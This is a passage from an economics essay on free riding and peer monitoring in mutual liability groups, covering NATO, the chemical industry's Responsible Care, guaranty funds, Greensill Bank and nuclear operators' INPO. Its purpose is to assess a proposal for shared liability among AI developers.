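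The finding about location fits Olson better than it first appears, because under the contribution rule a member pays according to what it stands to lose, and national income is only a rough guide to that. Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country on the enemy's border to value defense more. In a mutual liability group, the law or contract sets each member's share of a loss, so its stake is much easier to measure.

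Evidence from other alliances is less favorable to Olson. Joshua Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* describes his study as a response to earlier tests that left little reliable evidence of free riding by small members. According to Statecraft Lab (2021), Alley found that free riding based on economic weight was unusual. This may be because security is not fully shared or because members bargain over who pays.

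Low spending can also be part of such a bargain. In *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, Lanoszka argues that European allies agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons, and that what looks like free riding today reflects that deal. If so, military budgets don't capture everything the allies contributed. Small firms in a liability group might likewise accept restrictions on their activities instead of paying for inspections.

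### What changed after 2022

In 2026, small allies near the threat expect to spend a larger share of GDP on defense than the United States, the largest member. Lithuania expects to spend 5.33 percent, Estonia 5.11 percent, Latvia 4.92 percent and Poland 4.68 percent, according to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026). The United States expects to spend 3.17 percent, Germany 2.69 percent, Britain 2.56 percent and France 2.2 percent, according to Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026). The United States still accounts for a larger share of the allies' total defense spending than of their total income, but ICDS's figures imply that its share of spending fell from about 70 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2026.

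Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave European governments a larger stake in defense. They also faced pressure from the United States and from a target, set in 2014, of spending 2 percent of GDP on defense. CSIS counts 3 allies that met the target in 2014, 7 in 2022, and all 31 with armed forces in 2025. Because the threat and the pressure grew together, these totals can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

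The target itself seems to have had some effect. DW, the German broadcaster, listed ten allies that reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 percent in 2025, including large countries such as France and Italy and small ones such as Slovenia and Montenegro. So many countries would be unlikely to land just above the target if each were simply buying the defense it wanted. But three of the ten missed the target, according to ICDS, which reports that actual rather than planned spending was 1.86 percent in Czechia, 1.57 percent in Slovenia and 1.48 percent in Albania. A common minimum can raise contributions, but someone has to check what members report.

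The United States has also tried to use its own contributions as leverage. In June 2026, according to CSIS, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that American "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that such threats would work. A threat to withhold 14.9 percent of a small fund is more believable than a threat to stop defending Europe, but it also gives the other allies less to fear.

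NATO is therefore an example of free riding on cost, in which a large member usually pays more than its proportionate share. It resembles a liability group in that all members gain from a lower chance of disaster, but the danger in a liability group comes from its own members rather than an outside enemy. An ally can also pay for a larger army without having to inspect a competitor or accuse it of carelessness, which may be the hardest part of peer monitoring.

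### Rich and poor players in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can remove the problem of different interests because they decide what each player has and can gain. In a standard public-goods game, players receive tokens and choose how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. Suppose there are four players, and each token in the pot pays half a token to each player. Each token contributed then produces two tokens for the group but returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing, no matter how many tokens they have.

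Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Voluntary Provision of Linear Public Goods*, ran public goods games in which some players received more than others. Many people contributed, but rich and poor gave about the same number of tokens, so the poor gave a larger fraction of what they had. Theories in which players care about others or dislike inequality predict instead that the rich will give more.

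The rich players had more money but no more at stake, since each token in the pot paid everybody the same amount. The result, in which the small seemed to carry the large, therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Olson's prediction. The experiment shows that wealth alone doesn't make people contribute in proportion, but it is little evidence of how a firm would behave if a rule made it pay half of a loss. In a liability group, the member with the most cash won't necessarily do the most monitoring if its share of the losses is no larger than anyone else's.

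*Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2019) studies repeated games, in which a player can stop contributing if the other stops. Players can differ in how many tokens they start with and in productivity, which is how much each token they contribute adds to the pot. In the paper's model, extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but moderate inequality can help if the more productive player is also the richer one.

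For example, two players receive 100 tokens between them each round. Each token they contribute to a shared pot becomes 1.6 tokens, and they split the pot equally. If both contribute everything, each receives 80. A player who started with 50 gains 30 by cooperating, and one who started with 75 gains 5. A player who started with 90 would lose 10 and is better off keeping its tokens, so the other player can't induce it to contribute by threatening to stop contributing.

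Now suppose that each token one player contributes becomes 1.9 and each token the other contributes becomes 1.3. If the more productive player has 75 tokens and the other has 25, full cooperation gives each of them 87.5, and both gain. If the less productive player has the 75, each receives only 72.5, so the richer player would do better by keeping the 75. When Hauser and colleagues had people play such games, total earnings were highest when wealth and productivity went together, and cooperation quickly broke down when they did not.

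Players in these games free ride on cost, and in one case the free rider is the rich player. But the games are closer to a voluntary club than to a liability group created by law, because a rich player who stops contributing in the laboratory keeps its tokens and owes nothing, while a dominant member that stopped monitoring would still owe the largest part of the next loss. The result about productivity probably applies better to liability groups, because a large firm with skilled inspectors gets more safety for its money than an equally large firm without them.

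### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies faced public hostility and the prospect of stricter laws as a result. The main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Every member had to commit to it, but companies did not have to join the association.

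King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Companies were more likely to belong if they were larger, had well-known brands, or had high emissions for their line of business. This is roughly what Olson would expect, because a large, recognizable company loses more when the public turns against the industry.

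King and Lenox found that members of the program reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, after allowing for other differences. In its early years the program had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties, so a company could use the name without doing much of the work. The large companies had paid to create a shared reputation but had not set up a way to stop members from abusing it.

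The program's record is better on accidents, which are closer to a liability group's concerns. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion immediately costs its owner a great deal and embarrasses the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions attract little attention. The size of both estimates is less certain than their direction, because companies chose whether to join and the studies had to separate the program's effect from that choice statistically.

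Responsible Care also benefited companies that did not take part. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this damage shrank after the program began. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found that the program raised the value of the industry more broadly, so companies could gain without joining. Members still had some reason to stay, because the program might lose its credibility if a prominent company left.

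Responsible Care therefore shows free riding on reputation, both by outsiders and by members that did little. The fall in stock prices roughly resembles bearing a share of a residual loss, since companies lost money because of accidents they had not caused. But the market determined how much each company lost, and the money did not go to victims. A company could also hope that customers and investors would learn to tell it apart from its careless rivals, whereas a firm in a liability group can't escape its share that way.

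In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside auditors to certify each member's management system. This addressed the weakness that King and Lenox had identified. It also changed who pays for monitoring, because each member must now pay for its own audit and no large member has to inspect the rest. Small members can avoid that cost only by leaving the association. However, an auditor can confirm only that a company has procedures and follows them, which doesn't guarantee fewer emissions or accidents.

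### The Marine Well Containment Company

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for nearly three months. The industry had no equipment ready that could quickly contain a leak at that depth. The federal government suspended deepwater drilling, even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced they would build a containment system for the Gulf and committed an initial $1 billion to it, an average of $250 million each. They created a nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to own and operate the equipment. BP and several other producers joined later. The founders had large investments in the Gulf and stood to lose heavily if the suspension continued, so it made sense for them to act before smaller operators did. So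 far, this is what Olson's theory predicts for a good with high set-up costs.

Smaller operators still had to pay for access to the equipment, either as members who shared the costs or through a fee to cover a particular well. Federal regulators then made this hard to avoid by refusing deepwater drilling permits to any company that could not show it had access to equipment suitable for containing a blowout.

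A group of smaller producers arranged an alternative, using vessels and equipment from Helix, a contractor that had helped with the BP spill. In February 2011 Noble Energy, a mid-sized producer that relied on Helix, received the first permit for the kind of deepwater drilling that the government had suspended. Containment is close to Varian's best-shot case, so a second system may be wasteful, but the Helix system kept the largest companies from dictating the price of access.

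There was little free riding on the cost of the Marine Well Containment Company, because its owners could refuse to serve a company that had not paid. Some operators may have free-ridden on reputation, since the founders benefited every operator, including those that had not yet spent anything, when they persuaded regulators that the industry could control a blowout. The founders also bore the initial risk, because they committed their money before they knew how many others would pay.

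This arrangement only partly resembles shared liability. Members own the equipment together, but each remains responsible for its own spills, so ExxonMobil doesn't owe part of the bill if a smaller operator has a blowout. The containment company also responds to leaks after they begin and doesn't inspect wells to prevent them. It can get members to pay because a containment system can be withheld from firms that don't, whereas inspecting a dangerous firm benefits the others whether or not they pay. A permit rule could solve this problem by requiring each firm to pay toward inspections before it may operate.

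## Who pays when a small member fails?

In the example of firms A to E, all five could pay their shares of the $100 billion loss. If some can't, and the solvent members must cover the shortfall, the largest solvent member pays the most of it.

### How unpaid shares reach the largest member

Suppose D and E, which together hold 15 percent of the shares, cannot pay anything, and the law divides their part of the loss among A, B and C in proportion to their shares. A's share then rises from 50 to about 59 percent (50/85), B's from 20 to about 24 percent, and C's from 15 to about 18 percent. In general, a solvent member with share s owes s/(1 − u) of the loss, where u is the combined share of the members that can't pay.

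If A expects this, it will also want more monitoring. The table uses the same invented figures as before and assumes that A itself can always pay.

| Members that cannot pay | A's share | A's bill | Monitoring A would pay for | Yearly probability of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $50bn | $150m | 0.10% |
| D and E | 59% | $59bn | $158m | 0.085% |
| C, D and E | 71% | $71bn | $168m | 0.07% |
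| B, C, D and E | 100% | $100bn | $184m | 0.05% |

In the last row, A bears the whole loss, so it spends exactly what is best for the whole group. But its spending on monitoring grows much more slowly than the amount it owes. When D and E drop out, A owes 18 percent more but spends only 5 percent more on monitoring, because the first $150 million has already removed most of the risk.

A can't know in advance which members will be able to pay. If D and E had an even chance of failing together, A would plan for a share of about 54 percent. But that chance might be much higher after a catastrophe, because an accident at one AI developer could frighten investors away from the others. A young company that depends on new investment might then run out of money just as its bill arrived. A therefore has reason to check the other members' finances as well as their safety.

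Redistribution can also weaken A's incentive to limit the damage. Suppose A can pay at most $52 billion. If it owes only its own 50 percent, a quick response that reduces the loss from $100 billion to $90 billion saves it $5 billion. If it must also cover for D and E, it owes $59 billion without the response and $53 billion with it. Both amounts are more than A can pay, so it pays $52 billion either way and the response saves it nothing.

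This is the domino effect that Kornhauser and Revesz described among firms sharing a landfill. They first analyzed how to apportion damages among potentially insolvent parties in 1990, and in a later survey they conclude that whether joint liability or liability for one's own share deters better depends on how much money the defendants have. For a liability pool, redistribution works best if the largest member has much more money than it needs to cover its own share.

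### Moving dangerous work to small firms

A large member can also use a small one to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after people are exposed to them. The damages are large, so a company has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it time to arrange this. It can, for example, divest the dangerous tasks to a separate company, which then faces the lawsuits.

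In a later book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. This evidence is indirect, because small companies enter an industry for many reasons. *Liability and organizational choice* also points out that contracting out risky work can create more liability costs than it avoids, because a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care.

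A mutual liability group reduces the benefit of moving dangerous work to a small developer, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose A is considering a project that could cause $100 billion of harm, all of which A could pay for. If A runs the project itself, it bears the whole loss. If it hires F, a small developer with $1 billion in assets, and courts hold only F responsible, F pays $1 billion and the group must cover the other $99 billion. A owes half of that, and B, C, D and E owe the other half, so A has moved almost $50 billion of its risk to its competitors.

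Without the group, A would have owed nothing and the victims would not have received the $99 billion. So the group makes A more careful about what it asks F to do, though less careful than if A had kept the project. A small member gains even more by hiring F. E, with its 5 percent share, would owe only about $5 billion. If shares depended on computing power or revenue, a member that moved a project to F might also reduce its share of the liability for every other firm's accidents.

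### Did guaranty associations make insurers watch one another?

State insurance guaranty associations, Friedman's model for his AI proposal, have covered the debts of failed American insurers for decades. When an insurer fails, the association in each affected state pays its policyholders, up to legal limits, and charges the surviving insurers for the cost. The Becker's article *How one Pennsylvania payer's insolvency could 'shock' the health insurance industry* explains that each insurer's contribution depends on its market share. An insurer with a tenth of the relevant business in a state pays about a tenth of the bill, however safe it is. Friedman would base shares on risk instead.

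Economists have considered two effects these associations might have. Insurers might monitor one another because each could have to pay for the others' failures. Or policyholders might stop caring whether their insurer was sound, which would let insurers take more risk without losing customers.

*Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) compared the investments of property-liability insurers before and after states passed guaranty laws between 1969 and 1982. The investments became riskier, but the increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders. This makes sense if the guarantee was the cause, because shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds and other insurers pay much of the cost when it fails. A mutual insurer has no separate group of shareholders to profit at the policyholders' expense.

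Insurers close to failure may be the most tempted to gamble. Customers pay premiums before they make claims, so an insurer can in effect borrow by selling more policies. Bohn and Hall found that premiums grew excessively at property-casualty insurers in the years before those insurers became insolvent. Bohn and Hall compare the guarantee to deposit insurance, which gives depositors less reason to monitor their banks.

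More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect on customers. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared business covered by state guarantees with business that isn't. Guarantees generally made little difference to how insurers' financing responded to risk, except after the rating agency A.M. Best downgraded an insurer from A−, a key rating. Premium growth in the insurer's unprotected business then fell relative to its protected business.

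None of these studies observed insurers monitoring one another. Lee and colleagues' result is consistent with some monitoring, but any monitoring that took place was too weak to stop the increase in risk. Instead of monitoring, strong insurers can sell fewer policies in states where a competitor's failure could cost them money, or leave those states.

### Penn Treaty

Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania company, sold long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes and care at home. In January 2009, state regulators obtained a court order to rehabilitate the company. Nine months later they asked to liquidate it, arguing that higher premiums could never cover its shortfall. The Wall Street Journal reported that a court refused to allow the liquidation in 2012, the state lost its appeal, and the finances of Penn Treaty and its subsidiary worsened.

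A court approved the liquidation of both companies on March 1, 2017, when they covered 76,000 people, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Penn Treaty liquidation*. They owed about $4 billion and had $700 million in assets, according to Elevance Health's *Improving State Guaranty Funds Can Strengthen Consumer Protections and Market Stability*. The guaranty associations had to cover the remaining $3.3 billion.

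Health insurers paid most of the assessments because most states classify long-term care insurance as health insurance. Elevance Health, one of the insurers that had to pay, complains that life insurers sell most of these policies. KFF Health News' *Why One Insurer's Collapse Could Whack Insurers, Policyholders Across the Country* reported that Elevance (then called Anthem) expected to pay $253.8 million, Aetna $231 million and Blue Shield of California nearly $41 million.

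Anthem, the country's second-largest health insurer, estimated that it would pay only about 8 percent of the gap. Under the contribution rule, it had much less reason to monitor Penn Treaty than a dominant member would have had. It also expected to recover most of the money through premium surcharges and state tax reductions. Only the part of the bill that a member can't recover affects its incentive to monitor. If firm A in the five-firm example could recover 60 percent of its payments, its 50 percent share would have the effect of a 20 percent share, and it would want $104 million of monitoring instead of $150 million.

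The large insurers had plenty of warning, since regulators had said publicly in 2009 that Penn Treaty was beyond rescue. But they had no authority over its prices or reserves, and even the regulators spent more than seven years trying to close it. The insurers instead tried to reduce their own share of the bill. Healthcare Dive reported that before the liquidation, UnitedHealth led a group that wanted Pennsylvania to rank insurers by how much they had to contribute, with health insurers contributing the least. CNN (2017) reported that UnitedHealth and Aetna also challenged the classification of long-term care as health insurance, arguing that it was more like life insurance.

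The dispute continued after Penn Treaty failed, when the liquidator wanted to use its remaining assets to pay some benefits above the associations' limits. Anthem and UnitedHealthcare opposed this before the Pennsylvania Commonwealth Court (2021). Money spent this way could not reduce the cost to the associations, and so to the insurers that fund them.

The health insurers did get the national model law changed. In December 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, revised its rules for future long-term care failures. InsuranceNewsNet's *LTCi Liquidation Decision Could Undermine The Insurance Industry, ACLI Says* reports that the revision splits assessments between life and health insurers. In states that adopt it, the companies that sell most of the policies, and are best able to recognize bad ones, now have more at stake. But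 more insurers share the same bill, so each pays a smaller part of it.

### Greensill Bank

Germany's private banks have an arrangement with much stronger powers over its members. A statutory scheme protects each depositor up to €100,000, or up to €500,000 in some special cases. The banks' association runs a Deposit Protection Fund for amounts above those limits. Joining the association is voluntary, but members generally have to take part in the fund. They contribute in advance and refill the fund after a failure.

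Greensill Bank, a small lender in Bremen, belonged to both schemes. It helped finance the business of Lex Greensill, an Australian financier, by buying invoices that companies expected their customers to pay. Its balance sheet grew from €666 million at the end of 2018 to about €4.5 billion at the end of 2020. In March 2021 the German regulator BaFin closed the bank, which could not prove that it was owed some of the payments it claimed.

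Greensill Bank had about €3.5 billion in deposits. Bloomberg's *German Deposit Insurance Raises Fees by Over 50% on Greensill* (2021) reports that the statutory scheme covered about €1.1 billion of this and the voluntary fund another €2 billion. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) put the voluntary guarantee at about €74 million per customer, so even very large depositors had little reason to ask what the bank did with their money.

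Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and HVB, the German arm of UniCredit, were the largest contributors to the two schemes, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank Face Collateral Damage From Greensill*. Neither Deutsche Bank nor Commerzbank had direct business with Greensill. Banks had to pay an extra €275 million a year to refill the statutory scheme by 2024. Deutsche Bank expected to pay an extra €70 million in 2021 and €60 million in each of the next three years, a total of €250 million. That is nearly a quarter of the statutory scheme's shortfall, not counting any increase in its payments to the voluntary fund.

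The fund's formula reduces the burden on the largest members. The Association of German Banks' *By-laws of the Deposit Protection Fund* (2023) set the standard contribution at 0.06 percent of protected deposits, but deposits count for less as a bank gets bigger. Of the deposits that only the voluntary fund protects, the first €5 billion count in full and those above €100 billion count at 20 percent, with several steps in between. If the steps work like tax brackets, a bank with €200 billion of such deposits pays about 15 times as much as a bank with €5 billion, although it has 40 times the deposits.

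Risky banks also pay more under the by-laws, but contributions alone could not have prevented a case like Greensill. A bank with Greensill's deposits would owe about €1.4 million a year under the 2023 formula. The maximum risk surcharges would raise this to about €16 million, while the voluntary fund faced a €2 billion bill. The fund therefore has to find dangerous members before they fail.

### What the fund's auditors knew

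The banks have a separate Auditing Association that inspects the fund's members. *Nachfragen zu den Vorkommnissen bei der Bremer Greensill Bank AG* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), which contains the German government's answers to questions from members of parliament, describes the association's work on Greensill. In 2015 the auditors found isolated weaknesses but judged that the bank's risk management still met the requirements. They required the bank to hold extra capital, buy mostly short-term invoices and insure all of them against default. The bank later told BaFin that the auditors had relaxed their conditions in January 2018, after it made progress in fixing problems.

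The auditors returned in April 2019 and stayed until March 2020. On March 3, 2020, they warned BaFin and Germany's central bank that Greensill depended too heavily on companies owned by the metals magnate Sanjeev Gupta. They also ordered the bank to limit its protected deposits and reduce its exposure to Gupta. The bank replied that it could not reduce the exposure while the pandemic was depressing markets, so the auditors relaxed that requirement. The bank mostly complied with the others. BaFin ordered a forensic investigation in September and closed the bank on March 3, 2021.

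The banks' shared monitor did better than the accounting firm, which approved Greensill's annual statements without qualification every year, but it was little help to the members that paid. BaFin said it had already increased its supervision in January 2020 because of press reports, so the monitor was not the first to raise concerns about Greensill. The monitor's inspection also took almost a year, while the bank was growing rapidly.

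It is less clear whether the large banks saw the danger. Under the 2023 by-laws, people who serve on the association's committees must keep what they learn about other banks confidential and may not use it for their own bank's business. This rule protects competitors from one another, but it also means that Deutsche Bank can be heavily exposed to another member's failure without its risk managers knowing how weak that member is.

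The largest contributors do not control the fund either. Each big branch bank has one seat on the committee that decides on rescues and fines, while other groups of banks have eight. A decision needs at least six votes. This makes it harder for large banks to use the fund against smaller competitors, but it also stops them from acting alone on a danger for which they would pay the most.

The fund can exclude a dangerous bank, and Association of German Banks by-laws from the mid-2000s already allowed this. Under the current rules, the association must give six months' notice, and an appeal to its assembly suspends the decision. The fund must also keep protecting many existing deposits after a bank leaves. If depositors heard that their bank might be excluded, they might rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure that exclusion was supposed to prevent.

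Conditions are a more practical tool, because an appeal doesn't suspend them. Under the rules in force since March 2023, auditors can impose conditions if a single loan is as large as the bank's own capital, unless the loan is well secured. They can also act against a bank rated below A− whose protected deposits exceed 20 times its capital. A bank that wants to change its business model substantially may have to limit its protected deposits until the auditors have assessed the plan.

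The by-laws also address the problem that Ringleb and Wiggins identified. A company that controls a member bank must promise to repay the fund for any losses from rescuing the bank, even if the company is not a member. A large firm therefore can't escape the cost by placing dangerous business in a subsidiary. But a customer that doesn't control the bank doesn't have to make this promise, and a parent's promise is worth little if the parent fails too, as Greensill Bank's did.

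### Reducing what the group covers

After Greensill failed, the banks reduced the losses they would have to pay for. The Association of German Banks announced that from 2023 the fund would no longer protect insurers, investment funds and other professional depositors. It also set ceilings on coverage that fall in steps.

| From | Limit for a private saver | Limit for a business |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €5 million | €50 million |
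| 2025 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2030 | €1 million | €10 million |

Lower limits also apply at banks with little capital. Christian Sewing, who was president of the association and head of Deutsche Bank, called Greensill a turning point and said deposit protection should concentrate on people who really need it. The association expected 98 percent of private savers to remain fully protected.

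The cuts also give large depositors a reason to examine a bank before using it. German towns had lost the fund's protection before Greensill failed, but this did not make them careful enough. Many had deposited money there anyway, and together they lost hundreds of millions of euros. O'Donnell and Sims reported for Reuters that towns then began withdrawing money from other small private banks. The withdrawals hurt banks that had nothing to do with Greensill.

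A cap on what an AI liability pool covers would similarly reduce the largest member's bill. But depositors can protect themselves by choosing a safer bank, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have dealt with the company that caused it. A cap would leave these victims with less compensation and give members less reason to monitor one another.

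## Did large nuclear operators carry the small ones?

The American nuclear power industry is the closest existing match to a mutual liability group. Its operators owe money for one another's accidents, inspect one another's plants and jointly own an insurer. Because these arrangements began at different times, we can use their history to test whether sharing accident costs leads firms to monitor one another.

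### What each owner would owe

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident could collect damages and to cap the new industry's liability. Operators bought private insurance, and the federal government promised to cover further damages until the total reached $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes how Congress began to replace the federal promise at the end of 1975. If damages exceeded the private insurance, owners would have to pay up to $5 million for each of their large reactors. The $560 million total stayed the same, so each new reactor reduced what the government might have to pay. By November 1982 there were 80 reactors, and the government's share had fallen to almost nothing.

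Congress raised the charge to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and adjustments for inflation have since brought it to about $158 million. If that isn't enough, owners can owe another 5 percent, for a total of about $166 million per reactor. Constellation Energy, the largest owner, holds stakes equivalent to about 21 of the 95 reactors in the pool.

| | Owner of one reactor | Constellation |
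|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 1.1% | 22% |
| Most it could owe for one accident | $166m | $3.5bn |
| Most it could owe in one year | about $25m | $520m |

Constellation therefore has about 21 times as much reason as a one-reactor owner to prevent accidents at other companies' plants. But other owners would pay more than three-quarters of the bill, so Constellation isn't a dominant member like firm A, which owed half the bill in the earlier example.

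The scheme also differs from Friedman's default rule, under which the responsible firm pays until it has nothing left. A nuclear operator that causes an accident owes the same charge per reactor as every other operator. It would probably lose a very expensive plant, but it pays nothing extra into the shared layer for having been careless.

### Three years without mutual policing

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators had been legally required to share the cost of large accidents for just over three years, but they had no effective system for policing one another. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and press their owners to improve. Liability had not changed in 1979, so the accident seems to have prompted the monitoring that shared liability alone could not.

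Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, compares the 1975 layer to Friedman's proposal and argues that the layer had a weak effect because operators pay retrospective premiums only after a disaster. In Trout's account, operators created a mutual insurer and an effective self-regulatory body only after they had lived through a major accident and started paying premiums in advance. Trout therefore doubts that shared residual liability alone would make AI developers cooperate, and prefers compulsory insurance, ideally through an industry mutual.

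The dates don't fit this explanation well. Operators had owned a mutual property insurer since 1973 and already paid premiums in advance for their private liability insurance. They founded INPO before they set up the second mutual insurer in 1980. Paying in advance may have strengthened INPO later, but it doesn't easily explain why operators founded it.

A simpler explanation is that $5 million per reactor was too little to matter. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* put INPO's first annual budget at $11 million, and Intellispect's *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* gives its 2021 revenue as $104.9 million. The table shows how often INPO would have to prevent an accident that used up the whole shared layer for the savings in liability payments alone to cover those sums. The first column assumes 80 reactors, slightly more than the country had in 1979.

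| Who pays INPO's whole cost | First budget, $5m per reactor | 2021 revenue, $166m per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| All operators together | One accident every 36 years | One every 150 years |
| An owner of 22% of the reactors | One every 8 years | One every 33 years |
| An owner of one reactor | One every 5 months | One every 19 months |

Under the 1975 rules, no operator could have justified paying for INPO by itself, and even the whole group would barely have gained. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by a government watchdog group, quotes a federal commissioner who in 1985 cited a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. That rate is about one accident every 29 years. If INPO had prevented all of them, and each would have used up the layer, operators together would have saved about $14 million a year.

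Most severe accidents would not have used up the layer, either. Claims from Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the industry's history, did not reach it, so the other operators owed no retrospective premiums. Private insurers had $140 million available at the time, and claims and litigation eventually came to about $71 million, according to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

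The delay is therefore only weak evidence against Friedman, whose scheme would expose firms to much larger losses. It does show that a law can make firms share liability but leave them with too little at stake to act on it. Today's layer of shared liability is large enough that preventing one very rare disaster would repay the group for the cost of INPO, though it probably would not repay Constellation if it paid that cost alone. Olson would call this an intermediate group, because its members have good reason to monitor each other but have to organize to do it.

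### What changed after the accident

Devanney, a critic of the NRC, believes that the shared charge did lead operators to found INPO. In his account, Three Mile Island made them notice that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers. They may well have feared that Congress would raise the charge, but it did not do so until 1988, nine years after INPO was founded. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had also left the shared layer untouched.

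Another explanation is that operators discovered how much they could lose at their own plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attributes both INPO and the industry's mutual insurance to the large uninsured losses that Three Mile Island exposed. This explains why operators would want insurance and take more care at their own plants. It explains less well why a company would care about damage to another company's reactor, unless the two insured that damage together.

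The operators did share a reputation. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* traces how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, and its title describes their position: an accident at one plant could bring public anger and costly regulation on all of them, even those with good records. The government was also preparing to act. President Carter had appointed a commission to investigate the accident, and INPO acknowledges that the commission influenced the decision to create the institute.

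This explanation fits the timing best, because the accident sharply raised the threat of tighter regulation and did not change the legal charge per reactor. But the accident also made every operator think another one was more likely, which would have strengthened all the other motives, so the timing can't show how much each motive contributed. The small size of the 1975 charge is better evidence that liability contributed little.

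Firms can also protect a shared reputation by keeping quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Members of a liability group would similarly gain not only from preventing accidents but also from hiding evidence that could increase the damages they share.

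### How INPO inspects its members

INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant and its company's head office. The teams judge how people do their work against standards that INPO and its members write together, which often go beyond federal rules. At the end of the evaluation, they meet the company's chief executive. INPO also gives the plant an overall numerical rating, and in the 1980s the worst was a 5. It evaluates plants with poor ratings again sooner and makes extra visits to check their progress.

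According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), if a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter first to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done this by 2007, but it expected that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

INPO shares general lessons about accidents and equipment with all its members, but shares each plant's results only with the plant's owner. As with the German banks' auditors, an operator may therefore have to help pay for an accident at a plant whose rating it never saw. Members aren't allowed to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits. But secrecy also makes managers more likely to admit problems, because their competitors and the public won't hear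 about them.

Pressure comes mainly from other executives. In 2007 twelve chief executives and two presidents of member companies sat on INPO's board. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as calling chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. A chief executive might dismiss an inspector's complaint, but has to take it more seriously when it comes from people who run similar companies.

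Members supply much of INPO's labor. INPO had about 300 permanent employees in 2007, and about a third of its technical staff were on loan from utilities and abroad, usually for 18 to 24 months. In 2006 the industry also provided more than 600 people for short assignments, especially on evaluation teams. Companies with large fleets can probably spare staff more easily, but their staff return with experience of other companies' plants. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this kind of private benefit would lead members to contribute.

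Dues provide most of the money, and each company's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has. The retrospective layer also charges by the reactor, so members pay for monitoring in roughly the same proportions as they would pay for an accident. This is close to the arrangement that Olson thought would lead a group to buy the right amount of a collective good. Counting sites as well as reactors puts slightly more of the cost on small owners. For example, if dues were $500,000 per site and $500,000 per reactor, the owner of one reactor would pay $1 million, while the owner of two reactors at one site would pay $750,000 per reactor.

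INPO's 2021 revenue comes to about $1.1 million for each of today's reactors, some of it from sources other than dues. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million (quoted in Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A reactor that avoids one shutdown every nine years therefore recovers its share of INPO's cost, although not what it spends on following INPO's advice. An operator would have reason to take part even if it owed nothing for accidents elsewhere.

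INPO reports that the typical plant had about six automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most had none by 2007. Over the same period, plants went from running at 63 percent of capacity to more than 91 percent, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to a seventh of their former levels. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear with financial regulation, count INPO among the reasons for the industry's relative success in managing risk. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because the NRC and the operators were also learning from experience over those years. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar companies that stayed out.

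### Peach Bottom

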